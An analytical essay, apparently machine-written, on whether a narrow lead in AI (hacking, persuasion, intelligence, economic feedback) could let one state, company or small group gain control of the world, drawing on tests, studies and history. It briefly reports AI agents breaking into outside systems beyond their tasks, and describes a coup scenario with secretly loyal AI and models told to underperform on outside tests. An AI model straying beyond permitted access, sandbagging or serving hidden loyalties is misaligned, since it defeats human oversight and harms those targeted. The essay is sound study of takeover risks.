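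Simulated networks differ from defended national systems, mostly in ways that help the attacker. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI team watched for intruders or responded to them. The institute had switched off some of the network's usual Windows protections as well as the models' own safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A configuration error also let the models start closer to their target than the institute intended. The two earlier simulations were easier still, since they had no defensive tools and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms.

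However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it expects that the models can do more than it observed. The NCSC added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The tests therefore give good reason to worry about ordinary businesses, hospitals and local governments, but they provide much less information about a defence ministry with security staff on duty all night.

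### From a software flaw to a surrender

Breaking into a network is only an early step towards controlling a government. The attacker must find flaws in the right systems and keep access until the time comes to use it. It must then disable things the government cannot do without, and use that damage, or the threat of it, to make the government obey.

AI has clearly made it easier to find flaws in software. Mitre asked the Senate to imagine a model that supplied the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. A state with that much skilled labour could search most of the world's common software at once. But a flaw becomes useless to an attacker when the software's owner repairs it, and the owner can search too, with the advantage of having the source code. Some of a state's most important systems may also run on private software that an attacker cannot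 buy and study.

The tests provide the least evidence about whether a model could keep its access. The models finished within hours or days and did not need to stay hidden afterwards. A government trying to coerce another would need its access to last for months while the victim updated its software, replaced machines and looked for intruders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, stressed that the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

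AI could eventually make intruders harder to find. Just Security describes small AI programs that an attacker could leave on a victim's machines, where they would make decisions locally and keep changing their behaviour. But AI agents could also expose an operation. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and that several versions of Claude broke into other outside systems. An agent that strayed like this during a secret operation might alert the government it was spying on.

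Reliability is also harder to judge than a perfect score suggests. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of winning 12 runs out of 12. If it had the same independent chance of breaking into each of ten such networks, it would get into all ten only about 8 per cent of the time. An attacker could try again in a simulation, but in a real country one failed attempt might lead the victim to check the other nine networks. Failures matter less for blackmail than for a disarming nuclear strike, though, because an attacker with access to seven or eight of the ten networks could still do great harm.

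Cyberattacks have usually fallen short of predictions that they would decide wars. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, many experts predicted a sweeping cyber offensive when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The attacks played a fairly modest role, partly because a sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had large and lasting effects because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, complex secrecy rules get in the way, and few people have the necessary skill.

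Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of skilled people, and thinks this will greatly increase what cyber operations can achieve. An attacker might then prepare hundreds of operations at once but still not know how much damage they would do or how long it would last. The damage so far has been limited. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. This could cause hardship to people who rely on benefits, but it did not stop the British state from governing.

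Coercion is the hardest part of gaining control through hacking. Suppose an attacker shut off a rival's electricity, payments and telephones. The rival would try to restore them and disconnect whatever it could. If it had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to use them, unless the attack had disabled its nuclear command systems. Revealing access to the rival's systems to prove a threat would help the rival remove that access, and striking without warning would use much of it up.

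An attacker might avoid this problem if AI could break systems again faster than the victim could repair them. The attacker could then prolong the blackout and offer to end it in return for concessions. Nobody knows how a major power would respond, but a nuclear-armed government might well see the blackout as an act of war.

The evidence therefore suggests that superiority in hacking would give an actor a major strategic advantage at most. A state that could cut off power and water across a whole country for weeks might cause a catastrophic number of deaths. No test has come close to demonstrating this ability, and there is no evidence that it would make another nuclear power obey. Smaller states would be easier to coerce, but controlling them alone would not give an actor control of the world.

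### The head start and the defenders' response

In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from July 2025, the former US Navy secretary argued for getting ahead in AI for cyber operations because being first brings a "significant but perishable" advantage. A state with the best AI could repair its own systems before anyone attacked them, and plant ways into its opponents' software to deter them from any kind of attack. Danzig is sceptical of AGI and expects AI to advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others, so he wants the Pentagon to use what already exists instead of waiting for a general system.

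Danzig's argument supports the idea that a narrow lead can be valuable, but the benefits he describes are safety from attack and the ability to deter it, which fall well short of ruling other states. The lead also does not last, because other developers catch up, as GPT-5.5 did with Mythos. Even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's 2025 hacking tests. That gap has since narrowed, at least for models released before Mythos.

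The advantages a state gains from its lead might outlast the lead. Access to a rival's networks that it gained in April could still work in December if nobody had found it. But a rival that caught up in the meantime could use its own new model to search its networks for intruders. With a lead of only weeks or months, the leader would therefore have very little time to turn it into a lasting advantage.

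Defenders arguably gain as much from AI as attackers do. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes the NCSC's proposal for national defences in which some AI agents search friendly systems for weaknesses and others respond to attacks as they happen. CNAS notes that AI has, on balance, helped defenders so far.

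The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit more in the near term. AI can easily speed up finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving staff. The National Academies explain that defenders' work is harder to speed up, because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything people depend on. They think the balance could shift over a longer period, because defenders can see all of their own infrastructure and could use AI to check it continuously. Attackers would find it difficult to get a comparable view.

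CNAS also argues that if the most capable models become very expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for every system they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Current prices make this less worrying than it was in 2025. At $168 a run, a government could launch 10,000 attacks like those on Zero Energy against its own networks for less than $2 million. Real networks are larger and would cost more to test, but repairing everything the tests found would be harder than paying for the tests. Many organisations still run old equipment that they cannot patch.

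These comparisons assume that both sides have similar models. Anthropic told the world about Mythos and gave it to defenders first, but a government seeking control would have strong reason to keep its model secret, repair its own systems and leave everyone else's flaws open. Defenders elsewhere would gain nothing until they had a comparable model. But secrecy would also make it harder for the government to protect its own side. If it repaired widely used software for everyone, its rivals would benefit too, and a sudden increase in repairs might make them suspicious. If it repaired only its own copies, its businesses and allies would remain exposed to anyone who found the same flaws.

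### Reading a rival's secrets

Intelligence cannot defeat a rival by itself, but it can make other kinds of power much more effective. Allied codebreakers helped their armies during the Second World War, although the armies still had to fight. A state that could read a rival's military and diplomatic messages could learn which defences to avoid, which allies were wavering, and whether anyone had noticed its own secret operations. An attacker planning to disable a network might find the network's design documents more useful than a better hacking model, because it could use them to build an accurate copy and rehearse on it.

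Knowing a rival's secrets would also help in a crisis. Fearon compares nuclear confrontations to auctions in which states bid by taking risks. A state that knew how much risk its rival would accept could bid just above that limit, or give up if the rival was prepared to go further than it was. But a leader may not know their own limit until the crisis comes, and in that case no stolen document could reveal it.

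AI models may be among the most valuable secrets. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), many AI laboratories still have security closer to that of a university or a start-up, and experts treated the theft of weights as a strategic risk as well as a commercial one. Stealing a model could be the quickest way for a state that has fallen behind to catch up, so the leader could lose its lead in a single theft. OpenAI says the steps it took to secure Astra inside the company included stricter isolation and encryption.

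AI would help spies most by reading and sorting files. Copying thousands of files out of a network risks detection. Just Security suggests that AI programs hidden inside the network could act as "forward-deployed analysts", sorting the files there and sending home only the important ones. AI already does some of the work of breaking in. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

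Stolen information still has limits. A missile submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so its exact position may not appear in any file. Rivals can plant false documents, and AI could help them produce convincing ones in bulk. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for purposes including deception and cyber resilience. States that did so would make information stolen from them less reliable. Using a secret can also reveal that it was stolen. If a state kept avoiding its rival's traps, the rival would eventually change its codes.

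There is little public evidence about this route, because no outside test measures how much better an intelligence agency understands its rivals when it has advanced AI. From what is known, better intelligence alone gives neither a decisive nor a major advantage. But if a state already had another way to disarm its rivals, better intelligence might turn an uncertain plan into one its leader would trust.

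### Winning arguments and directing states

Persuasion could in principle give an actor control without any attack, because a government that wants to cooperate does not have to be defeated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was an AI system or a human, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

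The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
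| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. Some debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this only narrowed the gap. AI lost its lead only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, whereas a debater took around 95 seconds to write 54.

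Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's lead in persuasion to the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when it was slowed down. Propagandists could exploit the findings that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people were almost completely unable to tell when their conversation partner was giving them false information.

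The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did with their money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 did. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up. Still,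 it makes a lasting change in public opinion look much harder to achieve.

A foreign government would also struggle to reach enough voters. The study's participants had agreed to take a paid survey, but most voters would not choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. If the government did hold one such conversation with a tenth of a country's adults, and the effects matched those in the study, average opinion would differ by about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale some months later. That could matter in a very close vote. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, although nobody has yet tested this. Rival parties could also use AI to argue the other side.

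Directing a state takes much more than changing opinions about a policy. A president may listen to advisers they have known for decades, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already trusts. Even a persuaded president needs the support of ministers, legislators and military officers to give up something important, and they would have reason to ask why their leader had suddenly changed course in a rival's favour. The experiments involved donations of up to £1 and opinions on domestic policy, where far less is at stake than in surrendering territory or nuclear weapons.

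On this evidence, persuasion gives neither a decisive nor a major advantage. Slower influence may be more realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds and controls the most persuasive systems could gain power, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has complained that much of the technology shaping British public services and national security comes from abroad. If a country's officials, journalists and voters all relied on one foreign company's models for advice, that company's government might be able to influence many small decisions over several years. But Russia and China could keep foreign models out of their governments, and their arsenals are among those that anyone seeking to rule the world would most need to overcome.

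## Who could hold such a lead, and would it last?

A lead in hacking, sensing or weapons design is useful only until rivals catch up or learn to protect themselves. How quickly an actor could use its lead depends partly on what else it has. An intelligence service has secrets, an army has weapons and an AI company has the newest models, but an actor would probably need all three to try to take control of the world.

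### Spies, soldiers and companies

Turchin thinks an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower is most likely to hold such a lead, and names the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government as candidates. Such a service already has large stores of secret data and the experts to analyse them. It can also read all published research while keeping its own results secret, so he expects it to stay ahead of public knowledge. This seems to have happened in cryptography. One reader of his paper, who had worked in that field, said cryptographers generally considered the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. But the reader saw no reason to think the agency had a similar lead in AI, since it mostly recruited mathematicians rather than engineers and programmers.

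AI has also become much more expensive since Turchin wrote in 2018. He put the NSA's budget at around $10 billion a year. American technology companies plan to invest more than $500 billion a year in AI, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. An intelligence service could hardly match that from its own budget. It would do better to license or steal a leading model and train it further on secret data, which might give it a narrow advantage that even the model's maker lacked.

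Armed forces have the ships, missiles and sensors that could turn better software into power over other states, but they are slow to adopt new software. The Cipher Brief reports that the US military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model, and suggests that the country that equips its forces fastest may gain more than the one that trains the best model. Certifying the software may be easier than adapting to it. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) finds that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI's potential.

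An AI company gets new models before anyone else and has the computers to run them, but its government can search its offices and arrest its staff. Pimpale notes that usually only states can hold capabilities that work as open threats. A drone swarm would be valuable to an AI company only while the government did not know about it. A company would therefore need either a government's protection or enough secrecy to prepare an attack without any employee reporting it.

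### A few people with exclusive access

The holder could also be a small group inside one of these organisations. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways that advanced AI could help such a group seize control of a country. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey only one leader. AI systems might also have secret loyalties that security tests fail to detect. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

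Exclusive access would develop in two stages. First, fewer projects would be able to compete at the frontier, either because costs kept rising or because a government merged them into one. Then fewer people within the remaining projects would have access to the best models. A company might withhold a dangerous capability from the public and most of its own staff, but its chief executive might demand unrestricted use to work faster. A head of state could make the same demand on grounds of national security. These leaders might also direct more of the project's computing power to their own work.

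Davidson and colleagues expect the concentration to become extreme once AI can do AI research. Human researchers need access to the models they work on, but a project that replaced them with AI could leave its leaders in sole control of an enormous AI workforce. The leaders could then build better models without anyone else knowing how good they were, and could instruct a model to do badly on outside tests. In their fictional example, the head of an American government project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build secret loyalties into the military's drones and tanks, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

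A coup of this kind would give the group control of one country. Davidson and colleagues think it could lead to control of the world if it happened in the country at the frontier of AI after rapid progress had put that country far ahead of all others.

Much of this route depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in several fields and can replace most of a project's staff. With a narrower system, the leaders would still need engineers to maintain it and officers to act on its results, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. But exclusive access does not require AGI. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model. Executives or officials with the same authority could keep such a model for themselves. The head of an intelligence agency would probably get more from it than a company's chief executive, because the agency already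 has staff who secretly break into foreign networks.

Davidson and colleagues also list reasons why access might spread instead. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty appear after that. The cost of building a leading model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling by two-thirds a year. A follower two years behind would need about a ninth of the computing power the leader had used to reach the same level. Rising costs might leave very few organisations at the frontier, but many others could reach the same level a year or two later.

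### The timing test

An actor's conversion time has to be shorter than the time its rivals need to copy the capability or defend against it. Let *C* be the conversion time and *K* the time rivals need to copy the capability. Let *N* be the time before they notice the danger, and *D* the further time they need to build a defence. If all the clocks start when the leader first gains the capability, it succeeds only if

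*C* < *K* and *C* < *N* + *D*.

In their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the follower has to catch up before it can start on a defence. But some defences need no advanced AI, such as hiding missile launchers under netting. Secrecy still gives the leader more time, because rivals cannot respond to something they have not noticed.

Suppose a state needs six weeks to prepare a cyberattack with a new model. Its rivals need four months to build a similar model, or two months to notice the danger and another month to repair their most important systems. The attack is ready about six weeks before the defence.

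Suppose the same state uses AI to design a missile shield, which takes eight years to build. Its rivals see the first launches within a year and need three more years to add decoys and new missiles, so the shield is out of date four years before it is finished. Having the best AI in the world throughout would not help the state, because the delay comes from factories and launch sites.

These durations are only illustrative, but they show why it would be hard to gain control through a narrow lead. The fastest attacks, such as those on computer networks, are the least able to disarm a nuclear power. The measures that might disarm one mostly need equipment that takes years to build and is hard to hide. If a plan needs both, the slower one determines the conversion time.

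A short lead could also make its holder reckless. Pimpale argues that an actor willing to use a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to take the first workable one, since waiting would give competitors time to catch up. Turchin guesses that any decisive advantage from narrow AI would last no more than a year.

### How long leads last

Measured leads are shorter than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models. The AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The leading companies also overtake one another quickly. The median model to top Epoch's index of AI capabilities held first place for about seven weeks, although some may have lost it to a newer model from the same company. The Cipher Brief says that America's lead over China has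 shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, but gives no source.

By these figures, if a military took a year to certify the world's current best model, anyone would be able to download an equally good one about eight months before the certification was complete.

A lag matters more when the technology is improving quickly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that there is no single threshold of superintelligence that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week before China. If Chinese AI always remained nearly as good, China would probably keep its power. The same reasoning applies to narrower systems. If the length of hacking task that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about 36 to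 55 per cent as long as the leader can. That gap would help the leader break into more networks, but its rivals would still have plenty of capable AI to defend themselves with.

However, a secret lead may be larger than the gap between public models. Davidson and colleagues note that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and still had not released it when Davidson and colleagues published their report the following April. Companies will probably hold back their best hacking and weapons-design models for longer, or never release them.

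The real gap depends on how long each side keeps its models secret before releasing them. Suppose a rival's public models trail the leader's by four months. If the leader waits six months to release a model and the rival waits one, the rival is really nine months behind. If both wait six months, the gap is still four. A lead in one narrow ability could be even longer. For example, a navy might train an unusually good submarine detector on decades of secret recordings, and this would not show up in a public index of general ability. Nobody outside that navy could measure its lead, so the public figures are better evidence about AI companies than about spies and armed forces.

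### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A short technical lead might still produce a lasting economic one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies to find out when an early lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- the technology gap, *x*, which is the difference in how good their AI is;
- the deployment gap, *z*, which is the difference in how widely their economies use it;
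- the hardware gap, *h*, which is the difference in how much computing capacity they have to run it.

These gaps reinforce one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The leader also earns more, so it can buy more hardware and run more AI. But the follower copies the leader's technology and builds its own data centres, which tends to close each gap.

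The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, two equations describe what happens:

rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *βz*

rate of change of *z* = *ρx* + *bz*

Here *β* is how strongly use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology encourages use. The numbers *a* and *b* are how fast each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If *a* is −0.14, imitation alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. If *a* is positive, the leader's AI helps build better AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is an intelligence explosion.

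The economies converge if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*, meaning that the forces closing the gaps are stronger than the loop between use and improvement. If *βρ* is larger, even a small lead keeps growing, although each gap would have closed on its own.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its computers can run, so the hardware gap matters more. That gap depends on *c*, the rate at which it would change by itself, and *μ*, how strongly extra income adds to hardware. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the main condition for convergence becomes *a*(*c* + *μ*) > *βμ*.

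One of Sytsma's illustrative cases shows how much scarce hardware can change the result. It sets *a*, *b* and *c* to −0.15, *β* to 0.2, *ρ* to 0.4 and *μ* to 0.05. With plenty of hardware, *ab* is 0.0225 and *βρ* is 0.08, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, the left side of the condition is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the lead eventually shrinks. But the remaining gap would take roughly 30 years to halve, so scarce hardware can limit the leader without helping the follower much.

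Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying values. In about a fifth, the leader's and follower's incomes converged. In about half, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

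About 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps involved an intelligence explosion. Only 82 runs produced such a gap without one, 80 of them mainly because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. This partly reflects the values Sytsma chose. The model draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assume an intelligence explosion. Of the roughly 1,500 runs that do not, about one in 18 reached a hundredfold gap. These proportions are not forecasts, because nobody has data on how strong the feedback loops between AI's use and its improvement would be.

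The simulations give better evidence about whether rivals could still respond. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and had the follower act once the leader was five times richer. The follower's responses were "denial", which restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, and "containment", which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Follower's response | Hundredfold gaps avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps avoided, without one |
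|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Without an intelligence explosion, a determined follower could usually keep the gap from becoming extreme if it had some control over the supplies the leader needed. It would also have more time, because the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and runs without one generally took longer.

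### Which loops could run without AGI?

Even the simulations without an intelligence explosion assume that AI can do all the work people do. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, a lasting lead is still possible, but extra AI may bring diminishing returns when people do a meaningful share of the work. Sytsma does not apply the loops to narrow systems, so what follows is an inference.

An intelligence explosion is the hardest feedback loop to sustain without AGI. A narrow system could speed up AI research by writing code or designing chips, but if the improvements kept building on one another, they would probably produce AGI.

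The loop between use and improvement could work in a single field. A navy with more underwater drones would collect more recordings, train a better detector and have reason to buy more drones. A hacking agency could learn from every network it entered. But the agency would improve only the skill it was using, and each success might alert the people it was spying on.

Reinvestment needs only a profitable technology, so it could also work with a narrow system, if that system earned enough. Sytsma allows for annual spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national income, and the top of that range resembles mobilisation for war. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud computing was running at about 0.4 per cent of global income. A system that could do only a few jobs would be unlikely to justify spending 10 per cent, unless a government paid for it out of fear or ambition.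 Most of the economy would also still depend on human workers, and the leader could not add more of them by buying computers.

An economic lead without AGI would therefore probably grow more slowly than in the model, giving rivals longer to respond. It would also not amount to control. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey, and leaves open how such an advantage might become political or military power.

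### From superiority to victory

*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how an actor with superior AI can fail to gain anything from it. Once the actor has developed and deployed the AI, it must get a specific competitive advantage from it. It also needs a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into the result it wants while an adversary tries to stop it.

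The report considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from fields such as chess, athletics and finance. In each, better AI might be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. CSET expects only a few decisive advantages, because other bottlenecks and the adversary's countermeasures will limit what better AI can achieve. It also thinks one side's lead in AI may often be too small and brief to be decisive. Even a state with a long lead in recognising mobile missile launchers would have to get the results to its forces in time and deal with its rival's submarines.

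Three of CSET's six theories of victory are especially relevant to a bid for control. Under dominance, a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one. This has been the main American approach to AI. Under denial, a competitor prevents its adversaries from reaching their goals, as the United States has tried to do with export controls on chips. Under cooperation, competitors share the supply chain and the rewards.

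Only dominance would directly give one actor control of the world, but it also gives rivals the most reason to resist. Denial could help preserve a lead, but keeping good chips from rivals does not by itself make them obey. Cooperation could give the leader much of the wealth it might hope to gain from control, and would not require defeating anyone. A government with superior AI might therefore do better by not trying to rule with it.

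### Making control permanent

Even if an actor managed to overrule every other state, its technical lead would fade unless it could stop others from building better AI. Turchin's plan for stopping them is a worldwide AI police. The new ruler would monitor everyone who might build dangerous AI or other weapons that could cause a global catastrophe. It would then either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly in some safer way.

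The AI police would identify every laboratory and researcher able to build advanced AI, and would install monitoring equipment in the laboratories to detect early signs of forbidden work. Turchin compares this to what intelligence agencies already do, except that the new system would need to have no blind spots. He worries that a highly centralised system might develop a blind spot at its own centre, and suggests that a more distributed one might avoid this.

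Some advantages would be easier to turn into policing than others. A state that had won by reading all its rivals' secrets would already have most of the surveillance it needed. A state that had won through better nuclear planning would have to build that surveillance before anyone used the lack of it to catch up.

Turchin calls his plan dangerous but realistic and says he does not recommend it. He would prefer all countries to create a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, but doubts they will do so without an obvious shared threat, such as an approaching asteroid.

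David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, similarly thinks that a single country or coalition will probably gain a worldwide monopoly on military force within our lifetime. He sees the alternative as hostile powers building better AI and weapons forever, without any of them gaining a large enough lead to disarm the others. He finds the prospect of AI-backed domination alarming and would rather countries agreed to pause AI now. But he argues that if one power does come to dominate, it will have no race left to win and should stop AI development for a long time.

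Matolcsi mainly argues that keeping the peace requires less of an AI system than safely building superintelligence does. A peacekeeping system would only have to stop wars and prevent anyone from developing dangerous weapons or smarter AI. A system that designed its own successors would have to be wise enough to give them good values, and they would have to do the same for theirs, until nobody could understand the results. He suggests setting some deadlines in advance so that the pause on smarter AI does not last forever. For example, the world might allow the next increase in capability after 100 years.

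The pause would also entrench whoever imposed it, because nobody could develop the technology to challenge them. Stopping everyone else's progress is central to Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage. Pimpale adds that countries could create such an advantage without a war, through an enforceable treaty that placed AI development in a single international project and punished any country that left. The countries leading the project would then share control.

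Matolcsi has in mind AI of roughly human level, running in very large numbers. A power with only narrow AI would have a harder task. It could use software to search satellite images for hidden data centres or flag suspicious chip purchases, but people would have to investigate most warnings, inspect laboratories and deal with governments that refused entry. It might also need to keep watching for decades, since open research and cheaper chips would make forbidden work easier to hide.

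Some people doubt that the world is heading for one dominant power. A reader of Matolcsi's essay cited an argument that this outcome may seem natural only because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. The reader also noted that around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected a global war, a collapse in population or a world government by 2000. Matolcsi replied that Russell had not foreseen how little military technology would change. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against missiles. Matolcsi expects AI to bring back rapid change. By his reasoning, though, narrow AI would have to overturn the nuclear balance before anyone could dominate, and current evidence gives little reason to expect that.

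### Abuse, corruption and the temptation to build AGI

A power able to stop all dangerous research could also suppress all opposition. Turchin warns that the takeover might produce a worldwide totalitarian government, and that attempts to resist it could lead to catastrophic terrorism. He also thinks whoever took over would more likely be pursuing nationalist or sectarian aims than trying to prevent superintelligence. The AI police would therefore probably serve those aims first.

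Corruption might ruin even a plan that began with better intentions. Turchin describes "mafia states", whose officials care mainly about keeping their positions and making money in the near term. Such officials might take great risks with the state's AI if they expected to keep the profits and leave everyone else with the losses. They could also use it privately against business rivals or colleagues. In a world with several powers, a corrupt government eventually has to worry about stronger neighbours, but a world ruler would have no such neighbours.

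The holder would also be tempted to continue towards AGI. Matolcsi expects that the winners would have enjoyed making AI more capable and that the public would credit them with a great victory. Their AI advisers might also recommend further progress, because they would have learned their builders' assumptions. According to Turchin, a ruler that refused to build more advanced AI might not foresee new global dangers, but one that built it would have to find a way to control it.

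The ruler's strongest temptation to build AGI might come from concern for their own security. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AGI could replace these people, but a ruler with a sub-AGI system would still depend on most of them. To rule the world for long, that ruler would need the loyalty of a very large number of people in countries that were independent until recently.

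## Did earlier technological monopolies give one power control?

No state has used a technological lead to rule the world. The United States came closest to having the chance after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Allied codebreaking, the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the British battleship HMS Dreadnought involved less complete advantages, but each resembles a narrow lead in AI in some way that the American nuclear monopoly does not.

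### The bomb in American hands

In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin dates the American nuclear monopoly from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. This is the only period in which just one country could explode a nuclear weapon. The Soviet test was the ninth nuclear explosion, after eight American ones.

While the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, it had few of them, according to figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the confrontation over Berlin.

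| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total explosive power, in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States would have had trouble delivering the atomic bombs it had. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry a nuclear weapon, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the simulated bombs fell more than 3 kilometres away, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

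The Soviet Union had an army of about 175 divisions, which it could expand to 320 within a month. American officials thought this army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or two by some estimates. Their war plans therefore began with a retreat to Britain and the Suez area. A slow bombing campaign would follow while the United States raised an army large enough to retake Europe or threaten Russia directly. The planners did not expect nuclear weapons alone to defeat the Soviet Union.

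To turn its nuclear monopoly into control, the United States would have had to fight something like the Second World War again. It had too few bombs to start such a war with confidence in 1946, and by the time it had 170, the monopoly was over. But the arsenal was small partly because the country had demobilised, and a government that had kept its factories at wartime output and prepared from the start to use the bomb would have had a stronger force. The case is therefore good evidence about a state reluctant to exploit a monopoly, but weaker evidence about one determined to do so.

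### How long did Washington think it had?

American leaders did not know their own position well. President Truman kept the atomic bombs out of military hands in peacetime, and few people in the government or the armed forces knew how many there were. American leaders knew far less about the Soviet programme, because the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

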